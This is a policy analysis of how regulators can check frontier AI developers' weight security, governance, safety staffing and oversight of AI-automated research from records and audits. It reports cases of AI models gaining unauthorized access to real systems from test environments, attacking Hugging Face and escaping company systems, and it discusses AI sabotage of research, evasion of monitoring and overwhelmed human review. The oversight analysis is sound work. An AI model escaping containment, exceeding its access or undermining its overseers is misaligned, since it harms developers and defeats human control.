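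| Limits on outgoing data | Network settings and equipment records | Try to send out a dummy file of the same size |
| Confidential computing | Chip purchases and settings | Try to read the weights from a machine's memory |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Personnel and training files | Stage an approach to an employee and see who reports it |

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to attack a developer, from exploiting out-of-date software to planting a job candidate or breaking in with weapons. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

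| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interface to the weights, insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
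| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

RAND expected systems at SL1 through SL4 to "likely" stop the attackers each level was designed for. For SL5, it wrote only that one could plausibly claim this, and that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. It intended the lists of measures to guide security teams and said they were not a complete standard.

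Others have since tried to turn the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5), into a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data-center operators and national security officials, are developing a technical roadmap and a standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls in 10 families. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, which auditors already know how to use. Members of the RAND team proposed a national sprint toward SL5 in an essay published by the think tank IFP.

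The standard aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and workforce, which take longest. An official can already tell from building plans and contracts whether a company has begun designing a suitable facility or ordering the hardware. A company that has done neither is unlikely to have SL5 protection in two years.

### Existence, performance and sufficiency

A company that calls its weights secure is claiming that certain controls exist, that they work as described, and that together they would stop a particular attacker. These claims need very different evidence.

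An inspector can usually determine whether a control exists by reading documents and walking through the premises, and a single observation can be enough to show that it doesn't. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. An inspector who found one such laptop would know that the company had not met RAND's requirements for SL2, regardless of what other protections it had bought.

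The company or a regulator can check whether a control works by hiring auditors and penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission. Banks, cloud providers and defense contractors have done this for years. RAND's levels draw on the same practice. SL3 includes the requirements of NIST SP 800-171, which the US government applies to contractors that hold sensitive information, and SL4 includes the strictest general standard for cloud services used by federal agencies. SL3 also calls for attacks by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, and SL4 calls for practice thefts of the weights.

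Such tests produce specific findings, for example that a team failed to move a 2-terabyte dummy file out of the building during a four-week exercise. The finding applies to that team and those four weeks. A better team might have succeeded, and an engineer might open a new connection after the exercise. Testers therefore have to repeat the exercise, especially at frontier developers, which add computing clusters quickly.

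Whether the whole system would stop a given attacker is a matter of judgment. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The report's feasibility scores for each kind of attack are rough averages of expert opinion, because the most capable attackers keep their methods secret. RAND also says that most intrusions by such groups go undiscovered for years, so a company can't infer from a year without a detected intrusion that its defenses held.

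Repeated attacks make the judgment harder still. If each serious operation had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Nobody knows the real percentage for any developer. Companies try to lower it by adding layers of defense. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped nine attackers in ten, four independent layers would let through one in 10,000. But if one administrator's password opened all four, they would protect the weights little better than one layer. An auditor can count the layers and look for shared weaknesses, but can't rule out a weakness that nobody has found.

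The levels are therefore better at showing that a company falls short than at showing that it is safe. Inspection can establish that a control is missing, and RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of defense doesn't make up for a gap in another. Even when every control is in place, the conclusion that the company is safe is only an expert opinion. That opinion doesn't depend on AI evaluations, but it similarly lacks real-world outcomes to compare it with.

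Governments can improve the opinion in a way that companies can't, because intelligence agencies know more about the attackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments. An agency with a detailed account of a company's defenses could compare them with the threat assessments itself.

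### What is known about the developers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, is one of the more concrete public accounts of a developer's security. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April, after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify one another's identity. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work until their teams met set criteria, which most had done by early summer.

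An inspector could confirm nearly all of this from account lists, network settings and staffing records. But the post doesn't say how many accounts still have access, and a cut from 2,000 to 1,000 would mean something quite different from a cut from 50 to 10. It also doesn't say which exceptions the company allows to its block on outgoing traffic. An official could easily ask about both.

The post also admits that the hardening work largely missed the environments where outside organizations test Anthropic's models. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems from those environments. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in those incidents, but an audit limited to the company's own premises would not have caught the problem.

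Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic rates well on RAND's scale. The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security assessments had placed both companies at or below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, so it is hard to judge how thorough the reviews were. Rosen said on the record that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic's August risk report supports the general conclusion. According to Mehta, the company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. Companies have little reason to exaggerate such weaknesses, so the admission deserves more weight than an anonymous rating.

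A rating of "at or below SL3" is still too vague to act on. It could describe a company that lacks one minor measure or a company that hardly controls its employees' access. A government would learn more from a list of the missing controls, with the date by which the company expects to have each one.

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are also hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter state espionage. OpenAI is reportedly recruiting from the CIA. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team with experience dealing with intelligence agencies. Officials can easily verify such hires, but the hires show only that the company has the right people, not that those people have the authority to slow down research. Rosen says stronger security would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply-chain controls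 and restricting employees' access, all of which could delay new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more.

A 2026 case shows that people can gain unauthorized access to a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable at the time. The access lasted several weeks, and for roughly two of them it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the flaw from an outside tip, not its own monitoring, and closed it the same day. No weights left the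 company, so Anthropic could end the access by canceling the key, which it could not have done with a stolen copy of the model.

If a state had stolen a frontier model's weights, the public might not know. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The victim may not know either, and California's narrow reporting duty would not change this.

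### Where model tests come back in

Without testing a model, an official can check nearly all the security controls on its weights but can't judge how much protection the weights need. Developers' safety frameworks usually require stronger security as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, and developers measure those capabilities through evaluations. If an evaluation underestimates the capabilities, a developer can follow its framework and still leave the weights poorly protected.

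RAND suggests getting around this by applying strong protection by default to any potentially risky model that nobody has yet assessed. The long construction times support the same approach. A company that wants SL5 protection in 2028 has to start building before the model it will protect exists, so it must rely on a forecast of that model's capabilities. Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, but waiting for test results would guarantee that protection came late. According to Mehta, US officials recently revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A developer that began planning for state attackers only after such a result would have nowhere suitable to keep its dangerous model.

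A model can also threaten the company that holds it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic now lists the risk of its own models hacking their way out of its systems alongside the risk of theft.

Some protections against human insiders also help against AI agents. An inspector can check how many automated accounts have access to the weights, whether logs record what AI agents do, and whether anyone reads the logs. But RAND wrote its insider measures with employees in mind, who work at human speed and fear going to prison. Whether a sealed test environment will hold a model depends on how good the model is at hacking, which has to be tested. Anthropic has its models probe its test environments for weaknesses. A successful escape clearly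 shows a weakness, but a failed attempt may mean only that the testers didn't get the model's best performance.

A model's skill matters less against simple physical limits than against software that is supposed to detect bad behavior. A connection built to carry 10 megabits per second can't carry more, however capable the model using it, but this limits the model only if it can't reach another connection. This is a reason to ask about physical limits first in early reporting.

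AI also changes what outside attackers can do. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI had erased much of the gap in labor and tools between individual attackers and well-resourced state operations. RAND assigned attackers to its categories in 2024. If a criminal group can now do what only a state could do then, controls that stopped SL3 attackers in 2024 may no longer stop them. Someone has to revise the levels periodically, based partly on how well models perform in hacking tests.

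### Leaks that leave the weights in place

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory about distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from US frontier models since 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across many accounts and platforms. The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

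Someone can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without breaking into a data center or moving the weights. They can get the answers as paying users or through fraudulent accounts. Limits on outgoing data don't help much, because a billion tokens of English text take up only about 4 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of the weights, and look exactly like the product the company sells.

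RAND counted distillation among its 38 kinds of attack. One of its SL3 measures limits how many requests a user can make with the same credentials. An attacker can get around this limit by using many accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for a busy customer's use. Detecting such a campaign means finding connections between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions.

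A developer can count suspicious accounts and exchanges from its own logs, so these figures suit early reports, though the count depends on what the company considers suspicious. How much ability the copying transferred is far less certain, because measuring it would require reliably testing the student model and reliably estimating what it could have done without the copied answers. The advisory is better evidence that large-scale extraction took place than of how much the Chinese companies gained from it.

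Know-how can leak even more easily. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that methods and design ideas are in code, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away. It lists 44 kinds of attack and proposes five separate levels of protection for such insights. Even a government with excellent reports on weight security would therefore need to ask about distillation and know-how before concluding that a rival couldn't catch up.

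### What to tell the public

A detailed security report would help attackers. A spy could use a network diagram to decide where to start, and a list of unrepaired flaws would help even more. For this reason, RAND tells companies at SL4 to keep the sensitive details of their weight security secret. Even a rating published without details might direct attackers to the weakest company.

Complete secrecy would leave investors, customers and the public dependent on a company's word. Most of what they need to know is harmless to publish. A company could publish the standard it follows, the level it claims, who audited it and when, whether the audit covered contractors and outside testers, and how many serious findings remain open. It could give the government the findings themselves, the access lists and the network plans. Publishing the level may reveal some weakness, but a state intelligence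 service has other ways to learn that, and publication gives the company a reason to improve.

Anthropic already divides its reports in roughly this way. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has a public section on the security of model weights and a redacted appendix. For an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted text to an internal review team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. These reviews address the worry that a company will redact whatever embarrasses it. But METR reviewed the report at the company's invitation, and a government reviewer with legal authority would be in a stronger position to object.

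Inspectors can read the network plans and unresolved findings on the company's premises, without taking the details away. The engrossed Illinois bill would let developers require auditors to read such material on site. Inspectors can also run or watch the tests, and keep only a short record of which controls were missing, which failed, and when the company promised to fix them.

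## Governance, staffing and AI's share of research, shown in internal documents

An inspector who visits a developer to read its network plans can also ask for share registers, board resolutions, payroll files and meeting minutes. These show who owns the company, who can halt a training run and how many people work on safety. Most of them exist long before there is a model to test, so officials can get them early.

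| Fact | Where an official can find it | What it can warn of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Share register, charter, state filings | New owners who may loosen safety commitments | Control may rest on side agreements |
| Power to approve or stop a run or release | Board resolutions, safety framework, minutes | Executives overruling their reviewers | The people who hold the power may never use it |
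| Officer responsible for safety | Appointment letter, reporting line, budget | A vacancy or a conflict of interest | A title may carry no authority |
| Whistleblower channel | Policy and case log | Several similar complaints before a release | An empty log may mean that staff are afraid |
| Safety headcount | Payroll and team lists | Staff leaving or moving to product work | Companies define safety staff differently |
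| Computing for safety research | Cluster logs, sorted by team | A team that can't do its work | A percentage depends on the total behind it |
| Time for safety testing | Contracts, calendars, access logs | A rushed release | Testers may have had only a restricted version |

### Who can say stop

Basic facts about a company's structure are often on public record but can still go unnoticed. xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, a type of company with a declared public purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of developers by a US nonprofit, xAI still described itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025, before news of the change came out. Nevada's filings could have confirmed xAI's status, though they would have revealed little about safety. A Nevada benefit corporation must report on its public benefit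 every year, but it can leave out financial and proprietary information.

The power to stop a training run or a release matters more, and it is harder to determine from documents. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of its models, but the company's leaders can override it, and the Index recommends removing that power. The Index found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of senior executives. An official with the right to see board resolutions and committee rules could probably find out quickly.

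A company's governing documents can show that its board has the power to dismiss the chief executive, but not whether a dismissal would last. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI used this power to dismiss Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board.

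Minutes are a better guide to governance than organization charts because they record what people did with their authority. Suppose a safety committee reviewed 12 releases in a year and asked to delay three, and executives overruled it on two of those. An official could take those figures from the minutes. If the committee never objected, the figures are harder to interpret, because its members may have had no reason to object or may have learned that objecting was pointless. The official would then have to read the papers for one or two releases that had worried the staff.

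Officials can also compare successive versions of a company's safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Officials can find such a change without testing a model, and it may come well before the training run it affects.

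The Institute asked companies whether they had a written policy of notifying outside authorities if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI answered that it had no such requirement. Google DeepMind quoted its framework, under which it "aims" to share relevant information with governments where appropriate. The wording matters because an official could enforce a duty to notify within a fixed number of days, but would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a commitment that only states an aim.

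### What outsiders can compare

The Index is the broadest current comparison of these practices. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Institute staff gathered public documents, news reports and outside research up to June 3, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Seven independent experts then graded the companies. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades.

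Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. In governance and accountability, it received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral failed. These grades combine facts, mostly from the companies, with the panel's judgment. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

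Z.ai told the Institute that it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, run a live emergency drill in the past year, and named an incident commander with staff on duty around the clock. It has published no safety framework, and it skipped the questions on whistleblowing. A government inspector could check the drill against its date, attendance list and system logs, but the panel had only the company's statement.

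The whistleblower scores are more useful than the overall grades because they refer to specific rules. The Institute rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mainly from international standards. The table shows six of these criteria for the four companies with the highest averages.

| Feature of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone it covers can easily find it | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
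| Anonymous staff can exchange messages with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about top executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Written acknowledgment within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for a year after a case closes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measures of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 29 points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

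The first three averages are almost equal, but the policies have different gaps. An Anthropic employee can stay anonymous while answering an investigator's questions, but has no separate channel for a complaint about a senior executive. An OpenAI employee has that channel, but can't stay anonymous while answering questions. Google's score rests partly on its survey answers, because it doesn't publish a dedicated policy. A zero may mean only that the Institute found no information, so an official with access to the full policies might score them differently.

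Officials should look just as closely at whom the person responsible for safety reports to. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. An appointment letter proves that the officer exists, but to find out whether the officer is independent, an official would also need to see who sets the officer's pay and budget, and whether the same person is responsible for launching products. Meta is drafting a procedure under which safety complaints would go to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Employees might hesitate to file a complaint about the Chief AI Officer if that officer would receive it.

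No company in the Index scored above zero for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works, so outsiders can't tell whether employees trust it. A log showing the number of complaints, their subjects, and how long each took to resolve would help, but an empty log might mean either that the company is well run or that employees are afraid to complain. The Institute's suggested standard is an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The Index also covers how companies treat their critics. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but according to the Index, the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticize the company.

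### Counting safety staff and testing time

The Institute's survey asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team, with each person counted once. Although headcount looks like the simplest figure a company could report, only Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes.

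Suppose a company employs 40 people who study how to align future models, 60 who build filters for current products, 50 who investigate abusive accounts and 30 who work on safety policy. It could truthfully report either 40 or 180 safety staff, depending on which work it counts. An official should therefore ask for the number of staff in each type of work, and for the size of the whole research staff, because 40 alignment researchers are a large share of 200 researchers but a small share of 4,000.

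Tracking staff over time is more informative than counting them once. For example, monthly team lists would show how many of the employees Anthropic moved to security and alignment work in 2026 stayed there. They would also show a slow loss of experienced safety researchers, which a company can hide in a total headcount by replacing them with beginners.

Testing time is easier to define because contracts and access logs have dates. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release, two chose "more than two weeks" rather than the next option, more than three. That is less than the 20 business days the European Code of Practice recommends. The comparison is rough, since a company's own testers may have had longer, but it is enough to justify asking the companies about the difference.

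The kind of access also matters. OpenAI gave at least one evaluator a version of its model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind gave evaluators, at most, a version with some safety filters switched off. Testers may learn more in two weeks with the first than in a month with the second, because they spend less time working around refusals. An official can read in the access agreement which version an evaluator received and for how long.

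Dates can also show that testing came too late for some risks. OpenAI told the Institute that outside safety tests finished only after broad internal use of the model had begun. By then, staff had already been exposed to any risk that the model would sabotage research or break out of the company's systems.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing

Ordinary records could have shown whether OpenAI kept the best-known promise of resources for safety. On July 5, 2023, the company announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this effort over those four years.

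Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

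According to Fortune, OpenAI also never made clear how it would calculate the 20%, and different methods give very different amounts. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing when it made the promise and then used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years. A fifth of the original amount, spread over the whole period, is 20 units, while a fifth of each year's use adds up to 300 units. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

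To report any shortfall each month, an auditor would have needed the list of computing OpenAI had secured by July 5, 2023, a schedule for spending the team's share, and the cluster's logs of which team ran each job. Instead, the public found out after about ten months, from people who had left or were willing to talk to reporters. If a company makes such a promise now, a government could ask it to state the total, the period and the kinds of work that count, and to file the figures every quarter.

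Even with perfect compliance, the logs could have shown only that the team had the means to do the research, not whether the research was good.

### Two resignations in the fall of 2026

Employees who leave can describe things that logs don't record. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

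David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

An official can confirm the dates and the two people's jobs from personnel files. The rest is testimony, and its value depends on what each witness could see. Coxon's warning about extinction is a forecast, and Hubinger's estimate suggests that people who stayed at Anthropic share some of the worry. Robinson's judgment of OpenAI's culture is an opinion, but someone who led the writing of safety reports should know whether colleagues removed findings or cut testing short. The word "broken" doesn't establish that either happened, so an official would have to ask Robinson for particular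 cases and then look for the drafts and emails.

An official can check OpenAI's reply in the same way. If the company slows down when necessary, its calendars should show postponed launches and its minutes should record the reasons. The official could ask how many launches the company delayed for safety in the past year, how long each delay lasted, and who decided on it.

Two departures are too few to establish a trend, and people resign for many reasons. Comparing how often safety staff and other researchers leave would provide better evidence. So would exit interviews, if departing employees could speak to officials without risking their shares or breaking a contract.

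### When AI does more of the research

All these staffing figures rest on the assumption that people do most of the work, which is becoming less true. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reported that two leading developers separately disclosed information in the same week of September about AI's growing part in building its next version. As AI systems take over more research, a company can do more safety work with fewer people, or let its safety team fall behind without losing any staff.

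Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a falling headcount is hard to interpret, because it may mean that AI has taken over research tasks and also that fewer people are left to supervise the AI. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the supervision that research needs and what it gets. AI could narrow this gap by freeing people to check results, or widen it by producing more than they can check.

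A simple calculation makes the second danger concrete. Let n be the number of reviewers, h the hours each spends reviewing per day, V the number of AI outputs per day, and t the hours needed to review one properly. The largest share that people can review properly is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{n \times h}{V \times t}$$

If 200 reviewers each work four hours a day and spend 15 minutes on each output, they can review 3,200 of the day's 10,000 outputs, or 32%. If the company reported that people had reviewed 95% of the outputs, the reviewers would have spent an average of about five minutes on each. An official could do this arithmetic from staff lists and software logs, and ask what a reviewer can notice in five minutes.

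Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. Some are model tests and inherit the problems of all such tests, but several come from accounts and records. One is the capital share of research spending:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{spending on computing}}{\text{total spending on AI research and development}}$$

If computers are replacing researchers, the capital share of a company's spending should rise, but it can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $9 billion on computing and $3 billion on staff and other costs has a capital share of 75%. If it spends another $8 billion on one large training run, the share rises to 85%, although the same people are doing the same work. A breakdown of computing by activity would help distinguish the two cases, because Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift computing toward running models inside the company.

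Another measure is a list of the actions AI systems may take and the human approval each one requires. An inspector could ask whether an AI agent may launch an experiment, change the training code or spend a million dollars on computing time without a person's consent, and then check the permissions on the agent's account. As with a safety committee, practice may differ from the formal rule. For example, an engineer may be required to approve each request but provide little supervision because 300 arrive every hour.

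Companies could also track how researchers divide their time, although time-tracking software would raise privacy concerns. They could also count how often AI systems try to undermine research by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehavior. As safety inspectors in other industries know well, companies find more incidents when they improve monitoring, so a rising count may reflect better monitoring, worse behavior or both.

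Some measures rely on asking researchers how much AI has helped them, and their answers can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think people have become much better at judging their own speed.

### Quarterly filings on automated research

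ARI would require developers to report regularly on automation. Its blueprint covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The requirement applies to the whole company, including its smaller models. But a developer whose runs all stay below 10^26 FLOP would be exempt until the regulator changed the threshold, and more efficient training now allows even some leading models to stay below it. ARI would therefore require regular reviews of the threshold.

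The blueprint gives automated research its own reporting system partly because automation could make every other risk develop too quickly for rules and inspections to keep up. Human supervision also tends to shrink as automation grows, so a government that waits will have less to observe. Companies hold the evidence on whether AI research will accelerate itself or stall, and they have little reason to share it.

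ARI modeled the filings on two that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires from listed companies, a quarterly report (the 10-Q) and a prompt notice of major events (the 8-K). A developer would report on its automated research every quarter. If it discovered a material change between reports, it would have four business days to file a notice describing the change and any steps its safety framework required in response.

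The main figures would be ones that an auditor can check. The developer would report the share of computing used for autonomous work in each category of research, and how much of the AI's output people had examined. If AI systems produced 50,000 outputs in a quarter without human direction and people examined 4,000 of them, the review rate would be 8%. The company's own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had replaced, could only supplement these figures. METR's trial suggests that figures an auditor can check should take priority over such estimates.

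A review rate doesn't show whether the reviews are any good, so each filing would also have to describe human oversight against a fixed test with four conditions. People must be able to intervene before the AI's work enters the wider research process, and must actually do so. The volume and speed of that work must still allow a supervisor to assess each action. Supervisors must have the information and resources to verify safety, and the procedures must keep people in material control of the AI's decisions. The condition on volume and speed is the easiest to check, using the calculation above. Checking material control would require interviews and a close look at real cases.

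Filings would be confidential, except for public summaries in one of four categories, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI doesn't name the other three. The government would publish combined figures for the industry. Companies would have to keep the underlying records, and officials could examine them if a filing looked wrong. A company that lied or failed to keep records would face penalties, but one that corrected an honest mistake would not. No company would be punished for a truthful report alone, which matters because the government most needs to receive the most alarming figures.

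The reported share would depend heavily on how "autonomous" is defined. If an AI system designs an experiment and a person clicks "approve", a company could classify the work as human-directed and keep its reported share low, even though the logs accurately record the computing used. The regulator could define autonomous work as any job in which no person changed the design or spent more than a few minutes on it. The blueprint leaves such details to later rules.

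"Material" also needs a definition. If the autonomous share of computing rose from 20% to 35% in a month, some company lawyers would call the change material and others would wait for the quarterly report. A numerical trigger, such as ten percentage points, would remove most of the doubt, though companies might then manage their figures to stay just under it. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard AI disclosures could build trust as financial reporting did for securities markets. But investors read public filings closely and sue when they feel misled. Nobody outside the government would read ARI's confidential filings, so inspections would have to replace investors' scrutiny and lawsuits.

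In late October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on an ARI framework of this kind in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

### Voluntary publication or compulsory reports

IFP wants much of the same information but would obtain it differently. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a letter to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. In its response to the letter, IFP found good evidence that automation was advancing, but much less evidence of how far it would speed up progress. For example, Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

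IFP's list includes changes in the number of human researchers, how often people review or correct each type of AI task, and how much computing is used for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. It also includes the gap in ability between a company's internal and public models, which would require tests to measure. IFP wants companies to publish most of this so that outside experts can study it, but advises against requiring this by law. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

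IFP argues for openness on the grounds that leading companies in the United States and China already understand most of the general science, so publishing it would change little. It also notes that OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020 and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Both disclosures came before the commercial race began in earnest. In a more recent test of voluntary disclosure, the survey for the AI Safety Index obtained one headcount from nine companies.

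Chan and colleagues are closer to ARI on this point. They recommend that governments develop confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with the distribution of computing, the capital share, attempts by AI to undermine research, and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. But totals protect secrets poorly in a small industry. If only two companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. With five or six, the total would still reveal something about the largest.

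The two approaches could be combined, with a law requiring companies to report a few company-level figures in confidence and leaving them free to publish as much of the science as they liked. Incidents show why some reporting needs to be compulsory. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its models' attack on Hugging Face.

### Google DeepMind's 88%

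In October 2026, Google DeepMind published one of the few figures of this kind. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company said it saw no significant acceleration in its AI progress and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

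The two statements about code are compatible, because a person can give directions while AI writes the lines. But a company could choose whichever measure suited the impression it wanted to give, quoting the share of code that AI wrote to look advanced or the 88% figure to look careful.

The figure is also consistent with very different effects on productivity. Suppose every code change once took an engineer the same amount of time. If 12% of changes now take no human time and the rest take as long as before, the same staff can make 1/0.88, or about 1.14, times as many changes. If AI has also cut the human time on the other 88% to a tenth of what it was, they can make about 11 times as many. An official would need to know how long people spent on each change to tell these cases apart.

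The 88% also doesn't measure how much of the work people review. Someone who writes a one-sentence instruction has steered the change, even if nobody reads the result, and people may carefully read every change in the other 12%. Under ARI's proposal, Google DeepMind would have to report how much of its autonomous output people had examined. At the October rate, 1,200 of every 10,000 changes would be autonomous, and if people examined 300 of them, the review rate would be 25%. If the total grew to 100,000 while the 88% stayed the same, 12,000 changes would be autonomous, and examining 300 would give a review rate of only 2.5%.

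Counting changes also gives a corrected typo the same weight as new code that starts a week of experiments on thousands of chips. The share of computing used for autonomous work would reflect that difference. The company's software records should already contain most of the necessary data, since such records typically show who or what wrote each change and who approved it. An auditor could use them to reproduce the 88% once Google DeepMind had explained what it counted as steering.

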